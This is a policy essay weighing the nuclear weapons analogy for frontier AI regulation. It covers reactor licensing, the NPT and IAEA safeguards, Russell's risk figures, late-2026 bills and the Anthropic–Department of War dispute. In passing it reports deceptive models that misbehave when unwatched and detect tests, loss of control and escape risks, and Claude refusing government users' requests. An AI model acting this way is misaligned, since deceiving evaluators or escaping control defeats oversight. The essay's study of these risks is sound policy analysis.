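# Limits of the nuclear weapons analogy for AI premarket safety requirements

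## What is being compared: nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the release of AI models

The nuclear weapons analogy is the argument that AI resembles nuclear weapons in danger or strategic importance, and that this should shape how governments treat it. People apply it mostly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison appears to have prevailed over about fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and is now used throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. People who accept the analogy propose quite different rules based on it.

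Suppose a company has trained a model and plans to release it next month. One adviser cites the bomb to argue for premarket proof, which would require the company to show that the model is safe before releasing it, since a mistake could be as grave as a nuclear one. Another cites the bomb to argue that no private company should hold such a thing, so the government should take over the project. This is state control, which means government ownership of a technology or government command over who builds it and how they use it. A third mainly wants to keep the model, and the means of building it, away from hostile states and terrorists. This is nonproliferation, which is policy meant to keep a dangerous capability from reaching more states, groups or people.

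State control, safety review and nonproliferation policy interfere with one another when applied to the same AI model. If the state takes over the model, nobody needs to clear it for sale. A company whose model passes a safety review may sell it to anyone, including buyers whom a nonproliferation policy would exclude.

Each position has advocates. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead wants frontier model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". On the side of state control, Gibbons cites a 2024 report to the US Congress that recommended acquiring advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Advocates of nonproliferation study the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, or ask for an AI counterpart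 to the agency that inspects nuclear facilities.

The former safety lead uses the regulation of nuclear power plants as a model for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that regulates American nuclear plants, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) recount in *AI and the A-bomb*. Nuclear weapons may be the source of the alarm, but the proposed rules come from nuclear power. Reich (2026), a former US Secretary of Labor, moves from weapons to product regulation within a few lines. He argues that society does not let corporations invent new nuclear weapons, so it should regulate AI as a potentially dangerous product and hold companies accountable for wrongdoing. But the law forbids companies to have nuclear weapons, rather than regulating the weapons as products.

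### What premarket proof requires

Premarket proof is a rule that a developer must show that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it. An acceptably safe model may still carry some risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a regulator who is unsure can refuse to allow the release.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the company's experiments cannot settle whether the model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The company may still release the model under three kinds of rule: a simple testing rule, which requires only that it run the experiments; a disclosure rule, which requires it to publish the unclear result; and a liability rule, which requires it to pay damages if the model later hurts someone who can prove the connection. It may not release the model under a rule that requires premarket proof. Some testing rules also let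 the government block a model, but if the government must show that the model is dangerous, unclear evidence will often leave it unable to do so.

The closest idea to premarket proof in the research literature is "affirmative safety". As Hatz (2025) summarises it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, this idea from Wasil and colleagues would require developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. Hatz calls it a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation, meaning the regulation of power plants. Klyman and Piliero make the weaker proposal that governments consider requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before commercial deployment. They leave open whether a doubtful result would stop the release.

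A policy can borrow a good deal from nuclear practice without requiring developers to prove a model safe before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a US policy proposal partly modeled on the handling of nuclear materials. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and attach safeguards to each level, much as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and test whether the safeguards match the risk. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions, the proposal adds independent testing before deployment, a duty to disclose known risks, and possible civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal them. It does not describe any approval that developers of ordinary commercial models would need before release.

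### Weapons and reactors in American law

American nuclear law began with near-total state control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave it title to all fissionable material in the country, which meant plutonium, enriched uranium, and any other material that the AEC found able to release substantial energy through a chain reaction. Existing owners lost their title and received compensation. The AEC also owned every plant that produced such material, except small research facilities. The Act barred anyone from manufacturing, transferring or acquiring an atomic weapon without the AEC's authority, and the AEC itself needed the President's express consent, at least once a year, to build bombs. Anyone who passed on secret atomic data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

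The 1946 Act contained a licensing clause for civilian uses, and licensees had to be equipped to observe the AEC's safety standards. The clause was nearly useless for electricity because, with narrow exceptions, no licence could cover an activity that also produced fissionable material, and an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010), historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call the result a "virtual Government monopoly".

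Congress reversed its policy with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies under licence. According to Walker and Wellock, officials feared that Britain and, more ominously, the Soviet Union would pull ahead in civilian reactors, and that countries short of power would move closer to the Soviets. The hydrogen bomb had also made the arms race more frightening, which strengthened the wish to show that the atom had a constructive use. In their account, an immediate need for electricity had little to do with the change. Under the Act, a utility submitted a safety analysis for its proposed reactor, and the AEC issued a construction permit if it found the analysis acceptable. After the plant was built, the AEC had to determine that it fully met safety requirements before granting a second licence to load fuel and begin operation.

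This is premarket proof, or very close to it, and it comes from civilian nuclear power, where the state still kept some control over the technology. Companies could use fissionable material, but the AEC held title to it until a revision in 1964, according to an encyclopedia entry on the statute, *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The AEC also had to promote the industry it licensed, and Walker and Wellock think this combination gradually damaged its credibility on safety.

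U.S. law still treats nuclear weapons and reactors separately. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful for any person to develop, manufacture, acquire or possess an atomic weapon outside the government's own programme, under which the President may direct the delivery of weapons to the Department of Defense. It also makes it unlawful to own or use a reactor without a licence. A company can therefore apply for a licence for a reactor but not for a bomb, whatever safety evidence it offers.

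Klyman and Piliero hold that there are hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a power plant can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. Röhrlich, a historian of nuclear nonproliferation, disputes arguments of this kind in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She points out that most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where the line lay, and that political, legal and technical negotiation produced the thresholds now in use. The American record gives her some support. Between 1946 and 1954, Congress moved power reactors from near-total state control to private ownership, although the physics of fission had not changed.

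### The treaty and the inspectors

International law makes a similar division. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China.

Under Article I, these five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. Under Article II, every other party promises not to receive or make them, and Article III obliges those parties to accept inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith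 on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts weapons and encourages reactors, but it does not require anyone to prove that a weapon is safe. Its membership is nearly universal, with 191 parties according to the United Nations in *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). However, the Arms Control Association reports in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the parties failed for the third conference in a row to agree on a final document, this time amid a dispute over wording on Iran.

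The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities. Its inspectors compare a facility's nuclear material accounts with the state's declarations and then check that the material is physically there, which the IAEA likens to auditing a bank. They also check the building against the design the state submitted and take swipe samples of dust, which can reveal traces of undeclared plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Cameras, seals and satellite images help the agency monitor facilities between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had inspection agreements in force, and 144 of them had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency wider access (IAEA, 2025).

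Through these inspections, which the agency calls safeguards, inspectors check whether material has been diverted from peaceful use to weapons. Accounting for every gram of uranium at a plant does not show that the plant is safe to run. Inspectors also do not check the arsenals of the five weapon states, whose voluntary agreements cover some or all of their peaceful activities. An "IAEA for AI" that copied safeguards would therefore monitor who holds the technology and what they do with it, but would not judge whether a model is fit for release.

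The release of a model fits neither legal track well. A company may offer access to a model through its own servers, or it may publish the weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing comparable in nuclear weapons, and she adds that the harm from a released model comes after release, when people use it for malicious ends. A reactor licence comes closer, since a private company needs one before it can use a dangerous technology. But the AEC judged one plant on one site and could read the operating plan in advance, whereas a widely released model goes to a great many users whose plans no regulator has read.

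### What scholars have taken from the comparison

Hatz's review shows how researchers have dealt with this mismatch. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that linked AI to nuclear technology, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. After she excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations, 43 remained.

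Hatz sorts the studies into four problem areas. Studies of early development look at the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States unsuccessfully proposed international control of atomic energy. Work on international security adapts ideas such as deterrence, and treats advanced chips as a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments could control access to AI much as they control access to enriched uranium. Studies of international institutions most often use the IAEA as a model, though they also frequently criticise it. Studies in the fourth area, domestic safety regulation, rarely use nuclear weapons as a comparison. They draw lessons from nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, and examine regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Hatz finds this group relatively new and "quite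 optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

A search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will mostly find authors who think there are lessons to draw, so the 43 studies cannot show how many scholars accept the analogy. They are better evidence of which part of nuclear history authors draw on for a particular problem, and those writing about domestic safety rules draw on civilian industries.

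Critics often dismiss nuclear-inspired proposals because AI, unlike nuclear technology, is a general-purpose technology with uses across most of the economy and consists largely of software. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, as when scholars rework ideas about nuclear deterrence to think about rival AI powers. It can also help identify likely problems, since the failure of the 1946 American plan for international control suggests that rivals will reject any scheme that seems to lock in one country's lead. And because statesmen once took such radical plans seriously, it is easier to discuss bold ones now.

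That seems right, but none of these uses is a reason to adopt a particular rule. Hatz distinguishes them from transferring a policy directly, which she accepts would require close similarity. Premarket proof, state control and nonproliferation are all proposals to transfer a policy directly, so they need a stricter test. An analogy supports a policy only if the two cases share the features that made the policy work.

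If a frontier model could do as much harm as a nuclear bomb, that would be a strong reason to accept a burdensome rule, but it would not settle which rule to choose. Advocates of premarket proof have to show that AI developers can produce, and regulators can judge, the kind of evidence on which reactor licensing relied. Advocates of state control have to show that a government could take command of frontier AI without giving up most of its civilian value. Nonproliferation, to the extent that it worked, relied on material that inspectors could count and weigh, so its advocates need to find something in AI that governments can track about as well.

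## The case that the comparison supports proof before release

A regulator reviewing a new model can mistakenly allow a dangerous one onto the market or hold back a safe one. The asymmetric stakes argument for premarket proof is that the first mistake would do far more harm than the second and be much harder to correct. If this is correct, a regulator who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous should refuse to allow its release, as premarket proof permits.

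In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into the threshold scheme described earlier, in which the regulator sets a maximum probability for each category of risk. They illustrate the scheme with limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. They don't specify a time period. A real regulator would have to add one, because a limit of 1 in 100,000 per model allows a hundred times as much risk in a year with a hundred releases as in a year with one.

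A company could submit tests of the model's behaviour, including attempts to make it misbehave, and evidence about its internal workings. Wasil and colleagues describe a trial that mixes honest models with deceptive ones, which have learned to ignore instructions whenever the evaluator seems inattentive. All the models give the same answers during the trial, so the company has to identify the deceptive ones from their internals alone. The company could also offer mathematical guarantees about how it built the model, and show that it protects the model from theft and can respond to an emergency.

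They emphasize understanding this much because a good safety record can mislead. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that the equipment had not behaved as its designers expected, and that the absence of a catastrophe so far did not guarantee safety unless engineers completely understood the fault. Their nuclear precedent is the power reactor, whose designers must show American regulators that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

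### Russell's comparison with reactor failures

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, makes the best-known numerical comparison. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he put the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million per year. Because extinction would be far worse, he set its acceptable chance between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

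That last figure does not follow from the numbers around it. Whitworth lists AI executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which run from 10% to 25%. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives ten million, well above Russell's factor. Russell's factor fits an annual risk of about 1 in 1,000, which he does not mention. The executives were not giving annual risks, so dividing their estimates by an annual limit requires first deciding how many years they cover.

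Russell's starting point is also a thousand times stricter than the reactor requirement of once in 10,000 years that Wasil and colleagues cite. Russell thinks the limit for extinction should be ten to a hundred times lower than the nuclear limit, which would make it 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million per year if we started from their figure. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 per year, which would still be a hundred to a thousand times too high. Russell's conclusion therefore holds even under a much weaker nuclear standard, but it depends on accepting something like the executives' estimates, which other experts dispute.

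Almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a reactor, as Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article adds that inside an AI laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas an engineer usually calculates a reactor's failure rate from known parts. This difference is a reason to trust the AI figure less, but it does not make the AI system any safer.

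Russell wants governments to act on this reasoning. He told NDTV in 2026 that they should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which is also the first step in Wasil and colleagues' scheme. In a newspaper column that June, he called for licensing, with minimum safety standards for companies to meet before building and releasing frontier systems, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026).

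### The arithmetic of waiting

Let p be the chance that releasing a model causes a catastrophe, L the loss if that happens, and B the benefit that society gives up by waiting. On average, release costs p × L and gains B. It is therefore worth it only if

p × L < B, or equivalently p < B / L.

For example, if L is 100,000 and B is 10, in the same units, p must be below 1 in 10,000. If B is 1,000, p need only be below 1 in 100. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree a hundredfold about the acceptable risk, because one expects much more benefit from the model.

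Uncertainty about p often favours waiting. For example, with L still at 100,000 and B at 10, a regulator might think there is a 90% chance that p is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is slightly more than 1 in 10,000, so the regulator should wait, even though the model is probably a hundred times safer than it needs to be. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the 10% chance that p is 1 in 1,000. A test that ruled out this higher figure would justify release, which gives the developer a reason to produce evidence.

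But the formula assumes that waiting removes the danger. If waiting only lowers the chance of catastrophe from p to q, the amount to compare with B is the expected loss avoided, (p − q) × L. Suppose p is 0.1% and another year of testing would lower it to 0.095%. The year would prevent an expected loss of only 5, while B is 10, so the delay would not be justified even though the risk is ten times the limit. Supporters of premarket proof have to believe that developers would use the time to make the model safer, or at least to find out whether it is safe.

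Russell's comparison leaves out B because he takes only a limit on p from nuclear power. About eight billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-billion annual chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths a year, and a one-in-100-million chance to eighty. If we count only people now alive, limits this strict make sense only if a year of waiting does society less harm than eight to eighty deaths would. Someone who also counts future generations will put L far higher and may accept the limits anyway. Wasil and colleagues give a much more permissive example limit of 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to 80,000 expected deaths.

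### Why it matters that waiting can be undone

A company that wrongly delays a safe model can still release it next year, but it may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous one.

Suppose that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and that waiting would mean a loss of 10. If the company could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and keep the loss from a disaster to 1,000, the expected loss from release would be 1, and release would be worth it. If nobody could withdraw the model and the loss reached 100,000, the same chance of disaster would give an expected loss of 100, and it would be better to wait.

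A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose weights it has published. Some researchers also fear that companies will eventually be unable to switch off their own systems. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans, and alignment means making AI act as people intend. Russell compares such a system to a plane that carries everyone on Earth and never lands, and says it "has to work perfectly for ever, having never been tried or tested before."

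In most areas of safety regulation, society can learn from accidents. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think reacting after an accident may be too late for a system that surpasses human intelligence. They conclude that governments should allow the release of frontier models only when they can assure the public that the models are aligned and safe.

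Waiting does cause some permanent losses. If a delayed model would have helped find a cure, patients who die in the meantime cannot benefit from it. B has to include such losses. There is also evidence from industry that stopping is possible. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, and the company later said that the pause had ended on 1 October. An eleven-day pause tells us little about the losses from one lasting several years.

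A company that waits alone may also fall behind permanently. According to Fortune (2026), Russell says that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so unilaterally, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. A legal requirement would largely solve this problem among companies in one country, since all of them would have to wait, but it would not bind foreign rivals. Hatz recounts that the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that a leading AI team with equally good security would still have rivals close behind it. That team would have very little time for safety research just before it reached powerful AI. Ord's point suggests that safety work should start well before a model is ready for release.

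### What the bomb adds to the argument

The bomb makes a very large L credible. Even someone who doubts that software could kill millions of people must accept that a human invention could.

The comparison does not help us estimate p. A nuclear weapon causes a catastrophe because engineers designed it to destroy cities and a government decides to use it. An AI company usually does not intend a catastrophe, so p depends on what the model can do, who uses it and how well society can defend itself. The comparison does not help us estimate B either, because keeping nuclear weapons off the market deprives consumers of nothing, whereas holding back an AI model may deprive them of a great deal.

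The comparison with the bomb also doesn't show who should judge a developer's evidence, so supporters of premarket proof turn to civilian regulators. Mark and Scher draw on the FAA's certification of aircraft, the staged testing of new drugs, and the licensing of reactors. They would have regulators control training as well as release, and have developers make a safety case before development begins. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

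In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the best analogy for current models is to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He would require outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He thinks the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need more aggressive rules, so for him a comparison with nuclear materials would be a reason to go beyond the kind of testing that aircraft undergo.

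His proposal is somewhat unclear about who bears the burden of proof. He says in one place that the government should block or reverse a release if a model does not meet high standards of safety, which suggests that the developer must show that it does. But in his list of measures, the government may block a model if it determines, in light of the outside assessment, that the model presents unacceptable risks. Under that wording, an unclear result might not be enough to stop a release.

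Amodei also says he did not ask for binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law could easily have imposed pointless work while missing the most serious risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. This limits the asymmetric stakes argument in practice, because even if L is enormous, a badly chosen test can delay a model, and so lose B, without reducing p.

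### Is it a ban in disguise?

A developer could accept the arithmetic and still object that nobody can prove a model safe, so a law requiring that proof would prevent any model from being released. On this view, legislators who want to ban frontier AI should openly propose and defend a ban rather than leave officials to reject every application.

The premise has good support. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too new for good quantitative analysis. That year, Wasil and colleagues conceded that much of the evidence they wanted did not yet exist. Attackers could easily get around current systems' safeguards. Research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and frontier systems had few formal guarantees.

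A company would struggle to fill the gap with testing alone. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, it would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and Wasil and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The company could not run repeated trials of an event such as the permanent loss of control, so it would have to base its case on its understanding of the system.

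Defenders can reply that a temporary ban is the right result if developers cannot show that a model is safe, just as a plane that nobody can certify stays on the ground. They see the lack of evidence as a fact about the technology, and they do not think immature science is a reason to make the public bear the risk. Russell and some 800 others took this position in October 2025, when they signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely, which means new evidence could end the ban. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would instead ban artificial superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), so Congress would have to change the law to lift the ban.

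This reply works only if the ban is temporary. Russell thinks safe superintelligence is possible, though he calls the path to it long, narrow and difficult, and says companies are not on it. He says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see no way to build a safe superintelligent system. If they are right, a ban that lasts until someone proves safety will last indefinitely.

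A longer ban also has to remove more risk to be justified. With L at 100,000 and the loss from waiting at 10 per year, a one-year delay makes sense if it removes a risk greater than 1 in 10,000. A century's delay would mean a loss of 1,000, so it would have to remove a risk greater than 1 in 100. A regulator therefore has to ask how long the proof is likely to take, as well as whether the company has it today.

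The ban-in-disguise objection is strongest against a rule that covers every model or demands certainty. Wasil and colleagues want to apply their rule only to highly capable systems that present risks to society as a whole, so a company could go on selling models that fall below that level. B is then only the extra benefit of the new model over those already available, which may be much smaller than the benefit of AI in general. Russell comes close to demanding certainty when he says that people should not board his imaginary plane unless they are "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job. No finite amount of testing could provide that certainty, but a developer might eventually meet a limit of 1 in 100,000.

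### Proposals before Congress in late 2026

The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring proof before release. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would create a licensing regime in which developers of advanced models need approval before release and independent organisations check the models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford add that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The bill has not become law.

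An approval requirement keeps a model off the market until someone approves it. How close this comes to premarket proof depends on what the applicant has to show. Schiff's public reasons overlap with the asymmetric stakes argument. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he writes that he has heard for years about an existential threat to humankind, and that developers are already losing control of AI agents. But he chooses social media as his precedent, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

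Two rival proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The other rival proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

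Other proposals require an examination without requiring the developer to pass it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a framework in which a federal testing centre would evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas premarket proof would keep it off the market. A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but their letter leaves open whether an inconclusive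 audit should stop a release.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned outline from November 2026, relies on the nuclear comparison more than any other proposal does, but it does not ask for proof of safety. It would have the government treat AI "the way America already treats nuclear materials", dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. It argues for placing examiners inside companies because it is too late to prevent the harm once an incident has happened, which is close to the argument from irreversibility. Federal agencies would have six months to publish the hazard levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

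## The case that the comparison supports state control and nonproliferation

If a company built a nuclear bomb and proved that it could never go off by accident, no government would let the company keep it. Proving that the bomb explodes only when its owner wants it to does not settle who the owner should be, and a more dependable bomb is, if anything, more alarming in the wrong hands.

Advocates of state control apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that a state cannot tolerate a private body with the means to defeat its army or destroy its cities, and that frontier AI is giving companies that power or soon will. For them, the main question about a frontier model is therefore who commands it, which a safety certificate does not settle. They conclude that the state should, as it does with the bomb. The argument relies on a forecast of AI's power that AI executives often make themselves.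 It also assumes that a government would use the technology better than a company would, or at least has more right to use it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*. He called it "an insane proposition" that the American government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compared it to developing atomic bombs "by letting Uber just improvise". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the passage in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Part of Aschenbrenner's worry is that Uber might build the bomb badly, which a strict enough review could prevent. But reviewing how well the bomb was built would not solve the problem of Uber owning it.

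### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, a dispute over a military contract made the question of command a practical one. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved.

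In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet kill autonomously with enough reliability, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The label would imply that Anthropic endangered national security, while using the Act would imply that the company was essential to it. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing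 business with it.

The model's safety played little part in this dispute. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, which the department had granted after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had passed the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified work. Hegseth did not suggest at the February meeting that the models were unsafe, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. These security reviews fall well short of premarket proof of safety, but even a much fuller proof would not have ended the dispute, because the department objected to a supplier having a say in how it used the model.

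Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It held that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026). In October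 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Lin accepts that the department may take its business elsewhere, and hardly anyone denies it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who defends the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor that supplies a critical system while reserving control over lawful military uses. Any customer can refuse a supplier's terms, so the department can justify ending a contract without the nuclear comparison. The comparison matters for the stronger claim that the government may compel a company, ruin it or take over its work.

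### The private bomb-maker

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made the best-known argument for the stronger claim in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which appeared a few days after the break. He started from Amodei's January remark that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and asked what would follow if that were literally right. The United States was then bombing Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but could not do the same to North Korea because North Korea had them. Nuclear weapons therefore limit what even the strongest state can do. If AI is equally important, a company that builds it is building a power base that could rival the American military.

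Thompson concluded that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". He thought that unless Anthropic left decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, the government would destroy it or remove Amodei. He accepted that current models did not rival the military, so his conclusion depends on AI continuing to advance as Amodei expects.

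The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, reaches the same conclusion from the state's monopoly on force. A state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or protect the public. American law therefore lets a citizen own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. The owner of one nuclear bomb could not defeat the whole army, but he could destroy a city of his choice and the army could not stop him. Smith infers that a company demanding full control over frontier AI is in effect demanding the right to possess nuclear weapons. He does not think competition would solve the problem, because several companies with superintelligent systems would rule as a group of warlords.

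Smith's principle is about possession, whereas the dispute was about two clauses in a contract. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would still have held the model and could still have trained a stronger one. The same is true of every rival that did accept those terms. Anyone who takes the monopoly on force seriously has to object to all of these companies holding such models, however cooperative the companies are.

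In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026) of the venture capital firm a16z imagines that President Truman learns in mid-1945 that the McBombalds Corporation, a maker of fast food and weapons, has tested an atomic bomb. Truman wants to buy two bombs to avoid invading Japan. The company will sell him only bombs with a switch that disarms them near a population centre, while it keeps its own arsenal and the ability to turn the switch off. Torenberg admits that the right answer is not obvious, but he thinks people who object to government control must explain why someone else deserves the power.

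The story works because Truman has no other supplier and the seller keeps a better weapon than the one it sells. The Department of War had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out in February. It is less clear how closely Anthropic resembled McBombalds in having a switch. Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. But the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A model that refused an order in wartime would trouble a commander as much as a disarmed bomb, whether or not anyone at the company had intended the refusal.

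### What states will do and what they should do

Some readers took Thompson's essay as an endorsement of the government's conduct. Gruber (2026) reports that the journalist Nilay Patel called it "a full-throated case for fascism", though Gruber himself read it as a case against rule by corporations. In an interview on TBPN, a live technology talk show, Thompson said the essay was "not a normative article" and that he regretted leaving out that caveat. When he wrote that an independent power structure was not tolerable, he meant that people with power would not tolerate it.

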